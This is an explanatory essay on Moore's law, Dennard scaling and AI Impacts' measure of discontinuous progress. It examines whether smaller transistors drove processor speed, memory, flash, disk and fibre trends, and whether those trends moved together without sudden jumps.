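# Moore's law as a shared driver of computing progress: linked trends without sudden jumps

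## Moore's law and how a jump in progress is measured

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a cheaply made computer chip doubles at a regular interval, about every two years after 1975. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a whole electronic circuit on one piece of silicon, and most of its components are tiny switches called transistors. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965. Since then, computers have become much faster, and memory, storage and communication have become cheaper. People usually attribute all of these trends to the shrinking of transistors, and often add that this steady cause explains why none of them jumped suddenly. Some now make the same argument about artificial intelligence, with growth in computing power as the steady cause.

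Testing that story takes some care over what Moore claimed, and over what counts as a leap.

### What Moore claimed in 1965 and 1975

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components per chip. Adding components spreads the price of the silicon and the package over more of them, but beyond a certain number, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the lowest-cost number at about 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, so he forecast 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

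According to the Computer History Museum's short account, *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964. The first point was a single transistor, counted as one component. Sixteen yearly doublings from there give 2^16, or 65,536, components in 1975, which is evidently where the forecast came from. Moore (2006) wrote in *Moore's Law at 40* that he had never expected much precision, but the new chips of the ten years after his forecast fell close to the line.

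In 1975 he took the growth apart to see what had produced it. Since 1959, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reckoned, component counts had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32. Together those give 640, which leaves a factor of about 100 that he credited to "device and circuit cleverness", mostly the squeezing out of wasted space. Because these factors multiply, the fair way to compare them is in doublings: of the 16, larger chips supplied a little over four, finer lines five, and cleverness between six and seven. So finer lines, the part that people tend to mean by "shrinking", supplied under a third of the early growth in component counts. (The split is not perfectly clean, since some of the cleverness also went into making the components themselves smaller.)

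Moore expected the gains from clever design to run out soon. In the densest new memory chips, a type called charge-coupled devices, the components already sat side by side, and he thought better packing could yield at most another factor of four. Without those gains, he expected the pace to slow to roughly a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

Moore predicted the new pace fairly accurately but was wrong about when it would begin. Several charge-coupled memories in Intel's laboratory had persuaded him that yearly doubling would last a few more years. But those memories lost bits when radiation from their own packaging hit them, and Intel abandoned the successors to its first charge-coupled memory product. *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) showed, with two more decades of data, that the slope had changed immediately.

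### Cost and speed are separate claims

Moore remarked in 1995 that the name "Moore's law" had come to cover almost anything in the chip industry that forms a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Of these added meanings, cost and speed cause the most confusion.

Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which folds two claims into one. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, pulls them apart with a simple identity:

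cost per component = (processing cost per area of good silicon × chip area) ÷ components per chip

Moore's law covers only the number of components on a chip. A manufacturer could keep pace with it by doubling a chip's area, without making each component cheaper. For the cost per component to fall, each component must take up less silicon, and the cost of processing a given area of silicon must not rise enough to cancel the gain. For decades, both conditions held. Each new generation of manufacturing cut the smallest feature on a chip by about 30 percent, which roughly halves the area of a component (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and larger wafers kept the cost per area nearly flat. Flamm calculates that cost per transistor would fall about 21 percent a year with a new generation every three years, and almost 30 percent a year with one every two years. In 1965, Moore also predicted that a component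 in 1970 would cost a tenth as much, but this was a separate prediction that could have failed even if his component counts were right.

Speed is even more loosely connected to Moore's law. The 1965 article mentions in passing that smaller circuits can run faster for the same power per unit of area, an early hint of what engineers later called Dennard scaling, which stopped holding in the mid-2000s. Moore did not make the popular claim that computers double in power every 18 months. "I never said 18 months," Moore (2003) told a conference of chip designers in *Keynote Transcript*. A colleague at Intel had worked out that figure for processor performance, though on Intel's own data the doubling had taken about 20 months. Flamm instead traces the figure to memory chips, which quadrupled in capacity every three years and so doubled every 18 months. In both accounts, the figure describes a different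 quantity from the one Moore counted.

### Doubling times and straight lines

Anything that doubles at a fixed interval grows exponentially. If a quantity starts at N₀ and has a doubling time of T years, then after t years it stands at

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Over ten years, a quantity grows about 1,000-fold if its doubling time T is one year, about 100-fold if T is 18 months, and 32-fold if T is two years. Confusing the three intervals attributed to Moore therefore makes a large difference.

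On an ordinary chart such a curve lies almost flat along the bottom and then shoots up at the end. A logarithmic axis fixes this by giving equal distances to equal multiples, so that the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Taking logarithms of the formula shows why the curve straightens:

log₂N = log₂N₀ + t/T

That is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. A faster trend has a steeper line, and a change in the rate of growth appears as a bend. Moore drew his 1965 chart this way, with powers of two on the vertical axis. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* applies the idea to microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's main work. The average rose from 2,308 transistors in 1971 to 58.2 billion in 2021, which is about 24.6 doublings in 50 years, or one every 2.03 years.

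On a chart covering 25 doublings, each doubling takes up very little height, so a product several times better than its predecessor can look like a wobble. Moore made a similar point in 2003 with a logarithmic chart of the industry's revenue. The dips barely showed, yet in 1974, and again in 1984 and 1985, Intel had to shed a third of its workforce. A straight-looking line is therefore weak evidence that nothing sudden happened, and a claim that a trend never jumped needs a numerical measure of jumps to support it.

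### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures a discontinuity, or jump, by how many years earlier a new result arrived than the old trend predicted. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for abrupt advances in the history of other technologies to help judge whether AI is likely to advance abruptly.

The group's own example runs as follows. A metric has been rising by two units a year and its last recorded value, five years ago, was 600. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have really passed, so the development came 95 years early:

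(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95

A jump of 10 to 100 years is "moderate" and one of 100 years or more is "large". AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" if it was also a clear departure from a well-established trend, which researchers decide by judgment, not by calculation. The label exists because, when data are noisy or sparse, a new point will often fall far from any line through the old ones.

The same calculation works for exponential trends, with doublings in place of units, but a jump takes a much larger improvement when the metric grows quickly. Suppose a metric doubles every two years and a new product appears one year after the last record. To count as a moderate jump, the product has to represent 11 years of progress, which is five and a half doublings, or about 45 times the previous record. A product ten times better than the record would be between five and six years early and would not qualify.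 A large jump would take an improvement of more than a quadrillion times. In a metric that grows by 1 percent a year, a 12 percent improvement in one year is enough for a moderate jump, and a little less than a tripling is enough for a large one.

Measuring jumps in years is useful to someone planning around a technology, who cares how early an advance arrives. But "no jump of more than ten years" is a much weaker statement about a fast trend than about a slow one, and computing trends are among the fastest there are.

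The size of a jump also depends on how one draws the old trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* assumes that a trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and favours exponential in doubtful cases. It uses the average rate between an earlier point and the latest one, rather than a line fitted through all the points. The choice of curve can make a large difference. The giant steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early against an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years early against a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster. Catching up to the old trend does not count as a jump, so if a metric stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress overnight, the jump is zero.

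AI Impacts chose its trends largely because someone suspected a jump in them. The group warns that the share of these trends that jumped is therefore a loose upper bound on the share among similar trends.

### A jump is not a change of pace

A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, and it can happen without a jump. Moore's law had one in 1975, when the doubling time lengthened from one year to about two, a change that didn't require any chip to arrive decades early or late.

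An invented series makes the difference plain. Suppose a metric starts at 100 in year 0 and gains two units a year until it reaches 108 in year 4. Three things might happen next:

| | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 | 116 |
| Jump | 108 | 140 | 142 | 144 | 146 |
| Trend break | 108 | 118 | 128 | 138 | 148 |

In the second row, the metric gains 32 units in year 5, which is 16 years of progress at the old pace. That is a moderate jump of 15 years, after which the old pace resumes. In the third row, the metric starts to gain ten units a year. The first fast year brings five years of progress at the old pace, so it is only four years ahead, well short of the threshold. Later points count for even less, because the researchers measure them against a past trend that now includes some of the faster growth. From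 the third fast point on, they would normally treat the new pace as a separate trend. Yet by year 8 the third row has overtaken the second and is 16 years ahead of the original trend, without having jumped at any point.

So the absence of jumps does not show that progress was slow, or that anyone could have forecast it from the old trend. Gaps in the record can also make a change in growth rate look like a jump. If records for the third row survived only for years 4 and 8, the same formula would give (148 − 108) ÷ 2 − 4, a jump of 16 years, where a yearly record has none. Real jumps and changes in growth rate do often occur together. Among the trends that AI Impacts studied, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted 15 with a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump.

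### The claim in three premises

Moore gave the idea of a shared driver its most confident form in his 1995 speech. "By making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously," he said, and he listed higher speed, lower power consumption, better reliability and, above all, lower cost. A shared driver in this sense is one input whose improvement raises several separate metrics. The usual claim about computing combines that idea with two statements about the historical record:

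1. One driver, the shrinking of transistors, fed several metrics of computing: speed and the cost of memory, storage and communication.
2. Those metrics moved together.
3. None of them jumped.

Any one of the three premises can be false while the others are true. Two metrics can rise together for unrelated reasons, and a metric that doesn't depend on transistors can still improve smoothly. Even if all three premises are true, showing that the shared driver is why there are no jumps requires a separate argument.

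## Which computing metrics depend on smaller transistors

The first premise, that smaller transistors improved every main computing metric, holds well for some metrics and badly for others. A smaller transistor takes up less silicon, and for about thirty years it also switched faster and used less energy. These changes directly affected processor speed and the price of memory chips. They affected hard disks and long-distance cables only indirectly, because progress there came mostly from advances in magnetism and optics.

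### Processors

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why smaller transistors are also better. Their paper, which the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints, dealt with transistors about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) in size. Their method divides every length in the transistor, and the voltage that drives it, by the same factor κ.

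The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) goes through the consequences. The transistor's area falls by κ², so κ² times as many fit on the same piece of silicon. Each one switches κ times as fast, which lets the chip's clock run κ times as fast too. The wires between transistors become shorter and so have less capacitance, meaning that they take up less charge at a given voltage. The energy of one switch depends on capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by κ³. For power per unit of chip area, this gives

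power density = transistors per area × capacitance × clock rate × voltage²
= κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ)² = 1

A result of 1 means that the heat coming off each square millimetre stays the same. Between one generation of chips and the next, κ has typically been 1.4:

| | Rule | One step, κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × κ² | about 2 times as many |
| Switching speed | × κ | 1.4 times as fast |
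| Energy per switch | ÷ κ³ | about 0.36 of the old value |
| Power per transistor | ÷ κ² | about half |
| Power per unit of area | unchanged | unchanged |

So a chip of the same size, with the same power draw and about the same manufacturing cost, has twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast.

The rule requires the voltage to fall along with the lengths, but in the late 1980s and early 1990s the industry kept the supply at 5 volts to suit the rest of the system, while the smallest features shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. With a fixed voltage, the last term drops out of the formula, and each step doubles the heat per unit of area. Voltages later fell, but power density kept rising. Makers got faster chips partly by letting them run hotter, until around 2004, when they could no longer remove the heat at a reasonable cost and clock rates levelled off.

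A program's speed depends not only on how fast transistors switch but also on how many instructions the processor completes at each tick of its clock. Extra transistors can raise that number only if architects use them to add cache (a small, fast memory on the chip) or circuits that work on several instructions at once. Flamm found that a small set of chip characteristics accounted for 99 percent of the differences in test scores among Intel's desktop processors. The weight of each characteristic varied a great deal from one test to another, so there is no single rate at which smaller transistors increase speed.

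Since the clock rates levelled off, makers have put many of the extra transistors into additional processors, or cores, on the same chip. A program gains from these only if it can split up its work. If a fraction p of the work splits perfectly across n cores, then a rule called Amdahl's law gives

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90 percent of a program's work can be split among cores, 16 cores make it 6.4 times as fast as one core does, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast. After the mid-2000s, then, turning smaller transistors into faster programs depended on software, which improves much less predictably.

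### Why each transistor became cheaper

The effect on cost reached more products than the effect on speed. Flamm's identity for cost has a shorter form, which drops the number of components per chip:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × area per transistor

The first term combines the cost of processing a wafer (the round slice of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once), the wafer's size, and the yield, which is the share of the silicon that ends up in working chips. The second term reflects density, and each new generation of manufacturing ideally halved this term.

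Each new generation needed more elaborate processing, which raised the cost per unit of area. Chip makers periodically lowered that cost by moving to larger wafers, since many steps treat the whole wafer at once. A 300-millimetre wafer, the size adopted around 2002, has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimetre one. From 1983 to 1998, the cost of each square centimetre processed rose 5.5 percent a year, but yields were improving, so the cost of each usable square centimetre rose more slowly. Flamm treats this second cost as roughly constant. Cost per transistor then depends only on the transistor's area, which gives his range of 20 to 30 percent a year.

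The interval between chip generations shortened from three years to two in the mid-1990s, partly by design. SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, sponsored a roadmap meant to speed up new generations by having the many separate technologies they required ready at the same time. Some of the regularity of Moore's law therefore came from planning.

Intel later published its own version of the calculation, and Flamm read the values off the chart. Each number is relative to 2002:

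| Year | Generation | Processing cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2008 | 45 nm | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

If each of the six new generations in those twelve years had halved a transistor's area and processing costs had stayed constant, the cost of a transistor would have fallen by a factor of 64. By Intel's figures, it fell by a factor of about nine, or 17 percent a year, which is below Flamm's range. Area per transistor fell by only 38 percent in most generations, mainly because the wiring between transistors had become so complicated. Processing costs also rose because the industry never moved to the next wafer size, 450 millimetres. Flamm is a little suspicious of the data because an identical 38 percent fall in five successive generations looks more like a long-run trend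 than an average of factory measurements.

These figures leave out some costs that do not fall with transistor size. Flamm cites an estimate that the cost of designing an advanced chip rose from under $30 million in 2004 to $270 million in 2014. A maker has to spread that cost over every copy sold, so only chips that sell in large numbers get most of the saving from smaller transistors. A cheaper transistor also does not guarantee an equally cheaper product. That depends on pass-through, the share of an input's improvement that shows up in the product made from it. For prices, Flamm's benchmark is complete pass-through, which economic theory predicts under perfect competition and constant returns to scale. He notes that real markets can give more or less. Kressel points out in *The end of Moore's Law?* that chips, apart from some memory chips, are a declining share of a whole system's cost,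 while software is a rising share.

### Main memory

A computer's main memory consists of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which the same Robert Dennard invented in 1968. Each bit takes one transistor and one capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Charge in the capacitor means a 1 and no charge means a 0. The transistor is a switch between the capacitor and a long wire, the bit line, which many cells share. To read a bit, the chip closes the switch, so that the charge spreads along the line and shifts its voltage slightly. In the common design, in which the line starts at half the supply voltage V, the shift is

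signal = (V/2) × C_cell ÷ (C_cell + C_line)

where C_cell and C_line are the capacitances of the cell and the line. The line's capacitance can be more than ten times the cell's, according to Semiconductor Digest's *The evolution of DRAM cell technology*, which puts the signal at 100 to 200 millivolts. At a supply of 3.3 volts and a ratio of ten, the formula gives 150.

Capacitors are harder to shrink than transistors because a smaller capacitor gives a fainter signal, while a smaller transistor still works as a switch. A smaller capacitor also has less charge to lose, and DRAM capacitors leak so fast that the chip has to refresh them as often as every 32 milliseconds. Engineers have therefore kept the capacitance up by making the capacitors taller or deeper as their footprint shrank. *Architectural Techniques to Enable Reliable and Scalable Memory Systems* (2017) puts the required capacitance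 at about 25 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad) and estimates that the capacitor's depth must double each time the cell's area halves. That may be a slight overestimate, because the capacitance of a plain cylinder depends on the area of its side wall. If the width falls to 0.71 of its old value, 1.4 times the height is enough. Even then, the ratio of height to width doubles with every generation.

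SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall* describes current DRAM capacitors as about 1,000 nanometres tall and only tens of nanometres wide, a height-to-width ratio close to 100 to 1. It gives their capacitance as 6 to 7 femtofarads and their charge as around 40,000 electrons. Designers have evidently learned to work with much less than 25 femtofarads. But TechInsights' *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond* puts the floor at about 7 femtofarads and predicts that further shrinking will need new insulating materials.

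Some of the gain in DRAM density came from changing the cell's layout. Designers cut the cell from 8F² to 6F², where F is the smallest feature a factory can print, which saves a quarter of the area without shrinking F. *NOVA* (2026) puts the newest generation in mass production at about 11.3 nanometres and describes a marked slowdown in cost reduction. In *The Future of Memory*, Dayo, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that new generations still make the cell smaller, but each cell costs as much as before because etching tall capacitors and building transistors that barely leak have become so expensive. By their account, the cost of a byte of DRAM has been flat for over a decade. Smaller transistors were necessary for cheap main memory, but they were not enough once the cost of making capacitors offset the savings.

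Even in circuits made only of transistors, the benefit of smaller transistors depends on what they have to do. Processor caches use an all-transistor memory called SRAM, whose cells have hardly shrunk since the 7-nanometre generation, according to Dayo and colleagues in *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025). An SRAM cell holds its bit in a pair of circuits that must closely match, and they explain that manufacturing variation at nearly atomic sizes spoils the match. Ordinary logic circuits can tolerate this variation because each stage restores the signal before passing it on.

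### Flash

Each cell of flash memory, the storage in phones and solid-state drives, is a single transistor with no capacitor. A layer in the transistor traps charge, which changes the voltage at which the transistor turns on, and the chip reads the bit by testing that voltage. Makers have increased flash density in three ways, and only the earliest relied on shrinking the transistors.

For years, flash memory makers shrank the cells. *Improving 3D NAND Flash Memory Lifetime by Tolerating Early Retention Loss* (Luo, Ghose and colleagues, 2018) puts the last generation of flat NAND at 10 to 15 nanometres. By then, cells held so little charge and sat so close together that each reduction in size caused more errors, because charge leaked away and writing to one cell disturbed its neighbours.

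Meanwhile, makers were storing more than one bit in each cell. A cell that stores b bits needs 2^b distinguishable voltage levels. The second bit doubles the capacity and raises the number of levels from two to four. The fourth bit adds only a third to the capacity but raises the number of levels from eight to 16. As the levels get closer together, wear matters more. *LaFlash* (2026) gives about 100,000 cycles of writing and erasing for one-bit cells and about 1,000 for four-bit cells. Storing more bits per cell doesn't require smaller transistors, and smaller cells make it harder because it needs precise control of charge.

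Manufacturers then began to stack memory cells in layers. *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (2025) dates the change to 2014, when Samsung launched a chip with 24 layers. Stacking allowed manufacturers to make features larger again, and Luo and colleagues give sizes of 30 to 50 nanometres for chips with 24 to 96 layers. The industry's 2015 roadmap, reproduced in *Critical Need for a National Initiative in Low Temperature Plasma Research* (2020), kept the spacing measure for stacked cells at 80 nanometres from 2015 to 2030, while projecting that the number of layers would rise from 32 to between 384 and 512 and the capacity of the largest chip from 256 gigabits to 4 terabits, a factor of 16.

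If a cell's area scales with the square of the spacing, an 80-nanometre stacked cell takes up about 28 times the area of a 15-nanometre flat cell on the same roadmap. Stacked flash therefore needs about 28 layers to match the density of the flat cells, and each further layer increases its density beyond theirs. Flamm reports that Micron, an American memory maker, stopped planning finer generations of flash at 16 nanometres because stacking with its existing processes was cheaper than further shrinking.

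Stacked flash still fits Moore's law as Moore stated it, because the number of components on a cheaply made chip keeps rising. This growth no longer comes from shrinking the components, which is the cause people usually give. It now depends on depositing many even layers and etching deep holes through them, which require different chip-making skills.

### Hard disks

A hard disk does not need a transistor for each bit. It records data in the magnetisation of a thin coating on a spinning disk, and a head floating just above the surface writes and reads the pattern. The measure of progress is areal density, the number of bits per unit of disk surface, which is bits per inch along a track times tracks per inch. IBM's first disk drive, in 1956, had 100 bits per inch and 20 tracks per inch, or 2,000 bits per square inch. The Computer History Museum's *2014* gives 4,040 × 192, or about 780,000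 bits per square inch, for an IBM drive of 1971, and a trillion for a Toshiba drive of 2015. Density therefore grew 500 million times between 1956 and 2015, or about 29 doublings.

The main difficulty was reading the smaller bits. A smaller bit has a weaker magnetic field, so engineers had to bring the head closer to the disk and find more sensitive detectors (Bajorek, 2014, *Magnetoresistive heads*). Two of these detectors came from physics unrelated to transistors. One relied on magnetoresistance, the change in a material's electrical resistance in a magnetic field, which Lord Kelvin discovered in the nineteenth century. IBM shipped the first drive with such a head in 1990. The other relied on giant magnetoresistance, a much stronger version of the effect, which Albert Fert and Peter Grünberg discovered in 1988 in stacks of magnetic and non-magnetic layers a few atoms thick. Their demonstration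 needed extremely strong magnetic fields, very low temperatures and a fabrication method unsuited to mass production (*IBM Deskstar 16GP disk drive*). IBM introduced a version that worked in a product in 1997.

According to the IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording*, disk makers coated disks with a paint of iron oxide particles for about three decades. They later replaced the paint with a thin metal film, and from the mid-1980s protected the surface with a hard layer of carbon.

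Disk makers did borrow chip-making methods, but they used them to make small magnets and coils rather than transistors. In 1979, IBM began building heads with two of these methods, photolithography (printing patterns with light) and thin-film deposition. According to the Computer History Museum's *1979*, the first such head had a flying height nearly 30 percent lower and twice the areal density. Robert M. White, writing for the American Physical Society, also describes a write head made by photolithography and a disk film made by sputtering, which deposits material atom by atom.

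Drives also contain chips. As bits are packed closer together, their signals overlap, and a chip can work out the most likely original pattern from the waveform. The Computer History Museum's *1984* puts the resulting gain at 30 to 40 percent, which is less than half of one doubling out of 29. That somewhat understates the contribution of electronics, since chips also help position the head and correct errors. Still, Analog Devices sells these chips, and its *Read-Channel Processor Uses PRML to Increase Capacity of MR Head-Based Disk Drives* lists them alongside better media, heads and positioning and doesn't suggest that they could replace any of these.

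Timing is the strongest evidence that disks had their own source of progress. Their areal density rose about 390-fold between 1956, before the integrated circuit existed, and 1971, the year of the first microprocessor.

### Communication

Long-distance communication depends on transistors for some of its parts and on optics for others. An optical fibre is a thread of glass that carries pulses of light, and the rate at which it carries data is

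capacity = number of wavelengths × bits per second on each wavelength

Optical fibre became practical mostly through advances in materials science and optics. Chemists had to remove light-absorbing impurities from the glass until a signal could travel many kilometres through it. Engineers had to make small, reliable lasers that emit at a wavelength at which the glass is clearest. These lasers are semiconductor devices made using deposition and lithography, but shrinking them doesn't improve them in the way Dennard described for transistors, because they still have to produce enough light at the right wavelength.

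Light fades with distance even in very pure glass. Early systems therefore converted the signal to electricity every few tens of kilometres, cleaned it up and sent it out again from a new laser, with separate equipment for each wavelength. The optical amplifier, which became practical around 1990, removed that step. It is a length of fibre containing a little erbium, and a separate laser pumps energy into it so that passing light comes out stronger. Because it amplifies a whole band of wavelengths together, an operator could then add wavelengths to an existing cable by changing the equipment at the two ends. Eighty wavelengths at 10 gigabits per second each, for instance, give 800 gigabits per second through the same fibre.

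The other term, bits per second on each wavelength, does depend on transistors. Electronic circuits switch the light on and off or alter it in subtler ways, others interpret what arrives, and faster transistors speed up both. In later systems, signal-processing chips also correct the distortion that light picks up on the way. At each junction of the network, chips route each packet of data. Fibre capacity is therefore the product of two terms with different sources, and much of the cost of a new route is in laying the cable, which smaller transistors hardly affect. Because the optical parts were new inventions, fibre is an obvious place to look for a jump.

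Better ways of packaging and connecting chips can improve the link between a processor and its memory without smaller transistors. Dayo and colleagues compare several such links. Moving a bit within a chip takes about 5 femtojoules of energy, while moving it across a circuit board to ordinary memory takes about 10,000. The difference comes mostly from the spacing of the connections, which is 0.028 micrometres on the chip and 730 micrometres for the solder bumps that join a chip to the board. A memory module has only 288 pins, and the board has little room for more copper tracks, so the bandwidth available to each processor core in servers has been stagnant since 2018, even though core counts rose. Stacking memory chips close to the processor helps, as does replacing copper with the laser and fibre links beside the chip that Kressel describes, which use less power.

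### Main driver, partial driver or shared methods

A simple test of whether a metric depends on smaller transistors is whether it kept improving, or would have, without further shrinking. Processor speed would have risen little, because both faster clocks and extra cores came from shrinking. The same is broadly true of DRAM up to the early 2010s. Flash density kept rising after flash features stopped shrinking, and disks were improving quickly before they contained any chips.

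| Metric | What smaller transistors gave | What else it needed | Role of transistor scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor speed | Faster switching until the mid-2000s, and more transistors throughout | Chip design, and software that can use many cores | Main driver |
| Cost of main memory | Smaller cells | Tall capacitors, tighter layouts | Main driver until the early 2010s, weak since |
| Cost of flash | Smaller cells until the mid-2010s | More bits per cell, then stacked layers | Main driver at first, minor since |
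| Fibre capacity | Faster electronics at the ends, signal processing, switching | Pure glass, lasers, amplifiers, many wavelengths | Partial driver |
| Disk areal density | Signal processing and control | Magnetic coatings, read heads, head spacing | Mostly shared methods |

Deciding how much a metric depends on smaller transistors is a matter of judgment, especially for fibre, where the answer varies with whether one counts the capacity of the glass or the cost of delivering data to a user.

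Markets, as well as shared methods, link transistors to the metrics in the lower rows. Computers have always been the largest market for chips, and Flamm describes a loop in which cheaper computers made it cheaper to model and design the next generation of chips. Sales of DRAM, the best-selling chip of its day, funded much of the early progress in manufacturing, and after 2000 flash took over as the first product to use each new generation. Disk and network makers were outside that loop but sold to many of the same customers. Someone who buys a faster computer has more data to store and send, and therefore more reason to buy a larger disk and a faster connection. This demand can raise several metrics together even when they depend on different physics.

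## How closely speed, memory, storage and communication moved together

The second premise, that the metrics moved together, could mean that they improved at the same rate, that they all improved, or that they sped up and slowed down at the same times. They all improved, but at different rates, and many technologies unrelated to computers improved too. Simultaneous changes of pace are the best evidence of a common cause. The timing of these changes matches fairly well among products that consist mostly of chips and poorly for communication, while the match for disks is uncertain.

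### Long-run rates

*What Next?*, a 1999 essay on research goals for computing, gives the popular account of linked progress. Every 18 months, the industry builds as much new storage and as much new processing power as in all the time before. The essay gives communication a different rate, citing a 1995 forecast that installed network capacity would triple every year and adding that growth had so far beaten the forecast.

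Long-term progress is hard to track through a single device, because the series ends when something else replaces it. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) instead measures how much information technologies can store, how fast they can transmit it and how fast they can calculate with it. Its storage series follows the best-performing technology of each period, from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks. Over more than a century, information technologies improved by 19 to 37 percent a year, while energy technologies improved by only 3 to 13 percent.

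These rates are slopes on a natural-log scale, so a metric with yearly rate k doubles every

T = ln 2 ÷ k ≈ 0.69 ÷ k years

A metric that grows 37 percent a year, compounded continuously, doubles every 1.9 years, while one that grows 19 percent doubles every 3.6 years. Over 20 years the faster metric improves about 1,600-fold and the slower one about 45-fold. So even within information technology, linked trends could diverge by a factor of more than 30.

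Narrower categories explain some of the spread. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reprints Benson and Magee's estimated rates for three kinds of storage, and *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) gives one for magnetic tape. *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport* (Amaya and Magee, 2008) traces radio from the wireless telegraph of 1895 onwards. Particle physicists have bought hardware in bulk for decades, so their purchases provide a convenient record for processors. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013) charts what a million dollars bought for a few large experiments over about 30 years.

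| Metric | Yearly rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Processing power per dollar, physics laboratories | 53% | 1.3 years |
| Storage on chips | 43% | 1.6 years |
| Magnetic storage | 32% | 2.2 years |
| Optical storage | 27% | 2.6 years |
| Magnetic tape, bits per dollar, 1952–2004 | 25% | 2.8 years |
| Wireless data rate, 1895–1979 | 5% | 13 years |
| Wireless data rate, 1979–2009 | 51% | 1.4 years |

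The periods and units differ, so small gaps in the table mean little, but the gap between chips and magnetic storage is large. At these rates, storage on chips improves about ten times as much as magnetic storage in 20 years. Yet the physicists found that the disk capacity they got for their money grew nearly as fast as processing power. The comparison depends on the years chosen, and one reason for their result may be that their purchases began in the 1980s, after the slower decades of tape and early disks.

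### Bandwidth and latency

Two metrics of the same computer part can improve at very different rates. Bandwidth is the amount of data that arrives per second, and latency is the wait before the first data arrives. The computer architect David Patterson argued in 2004 that latency had improved far less than bandwidth.

This is partly because engineers can add bandwidth by sending more data in parallel. Twice as many wires carry twice as much data, but no single bit arrives sooner. In a long cable, the speed of light sets a minimum delay. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs about 30 milliseconds to cross 6,000 kilometres, however many wavelengths share the fibre.

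Memory also shows a split between bandwidth and latency. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give rough figures for an ordinary memory module and for a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of DRAM chips piled on top of one another next to the processor. The module delivers 51 gigabytes a second and the stack 1,638, about 32 times as much. Both take between 10 and 100 nanoseconds to read a piece of data.

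Memory bandwidth, in turn, has grown more slowly than calculation speed. Between 2012 and 2022, by Ma and Patterson's count, the number of high-precision calculations per second on NVIDIA's graphics processors rose 80-fold, or about 55 percent a year, while the bandwidth of their memory rose 17-fold, or about 33 percent a year. The National Research Council had already warned in 2011 of a growing gap between processor performance and memory bandwidth. Bandwidth depends on the connections between processors and memory, which shrank much more slowly than transistors did. The gap therefore grew even though processors and main memory were the two products that depended most directly on smaller transistors.

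### Acceleration over a century

The rates above assume that each metric grows at a constant percentage. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested that assumption on Koh and Magee's data. They used six series: storage, bandwidth and calculations per second, each with a matching series for cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. If y is performance and t is time, their curve is

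log y = (1/λ) × log(1 + λ(α + βt))

The shape depends on λ. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary exponential, a straight line with slope β on a logarithmic chart. When λ is negative, the line bends upwards, and the doubling time is

T = ln 2 × (1 + λ(α + βt)) ÷ β

which changes by λ × ln 2 years for every year that passes. With λ at −0.05, for instance, the doubling time would shorten by about three and a half years over a century.

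For all six series, the best-fitting λ was below zero by a statistically significant margin. The result doesn't depend on that curve, because two straight segments, with their meeting point estimated from the data, also fit every series better than a single line. Nagy and colleagues could not tell whether the curve or the two segments described the data better. They warned against extrapolating the curve because, with a negative λ, it reaches infinity at a finite date, which no real technology can do.

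Storage, transmission and calculation all sped up over the century in question, but smaller transistors cannot be the cause, because the acceleration began before transistors existed. The transistor dates from 1947, and most of the century came before the integrated circuit. Nagy and colleagues cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found a major break in the trend of computing speed around the Second World War. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, points out that computing had already improved by seven orders of magnitude before Moore made his forecast, which roughly continued the existing trend.

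Koh and Magee suggest a broader cause. Information devices are easy to divide into modules, so engineers can improve one module without redesigning the rest. Engines and turbines are harder to divide this way. If that is right, the common factor behind computing metrics is how people design the machines, not a particular input.

Koh and Magee published the data in 2006, so the series that show this acceleration end before most of the slowdowns described below.

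### How much of a chip's improvement reaches the product

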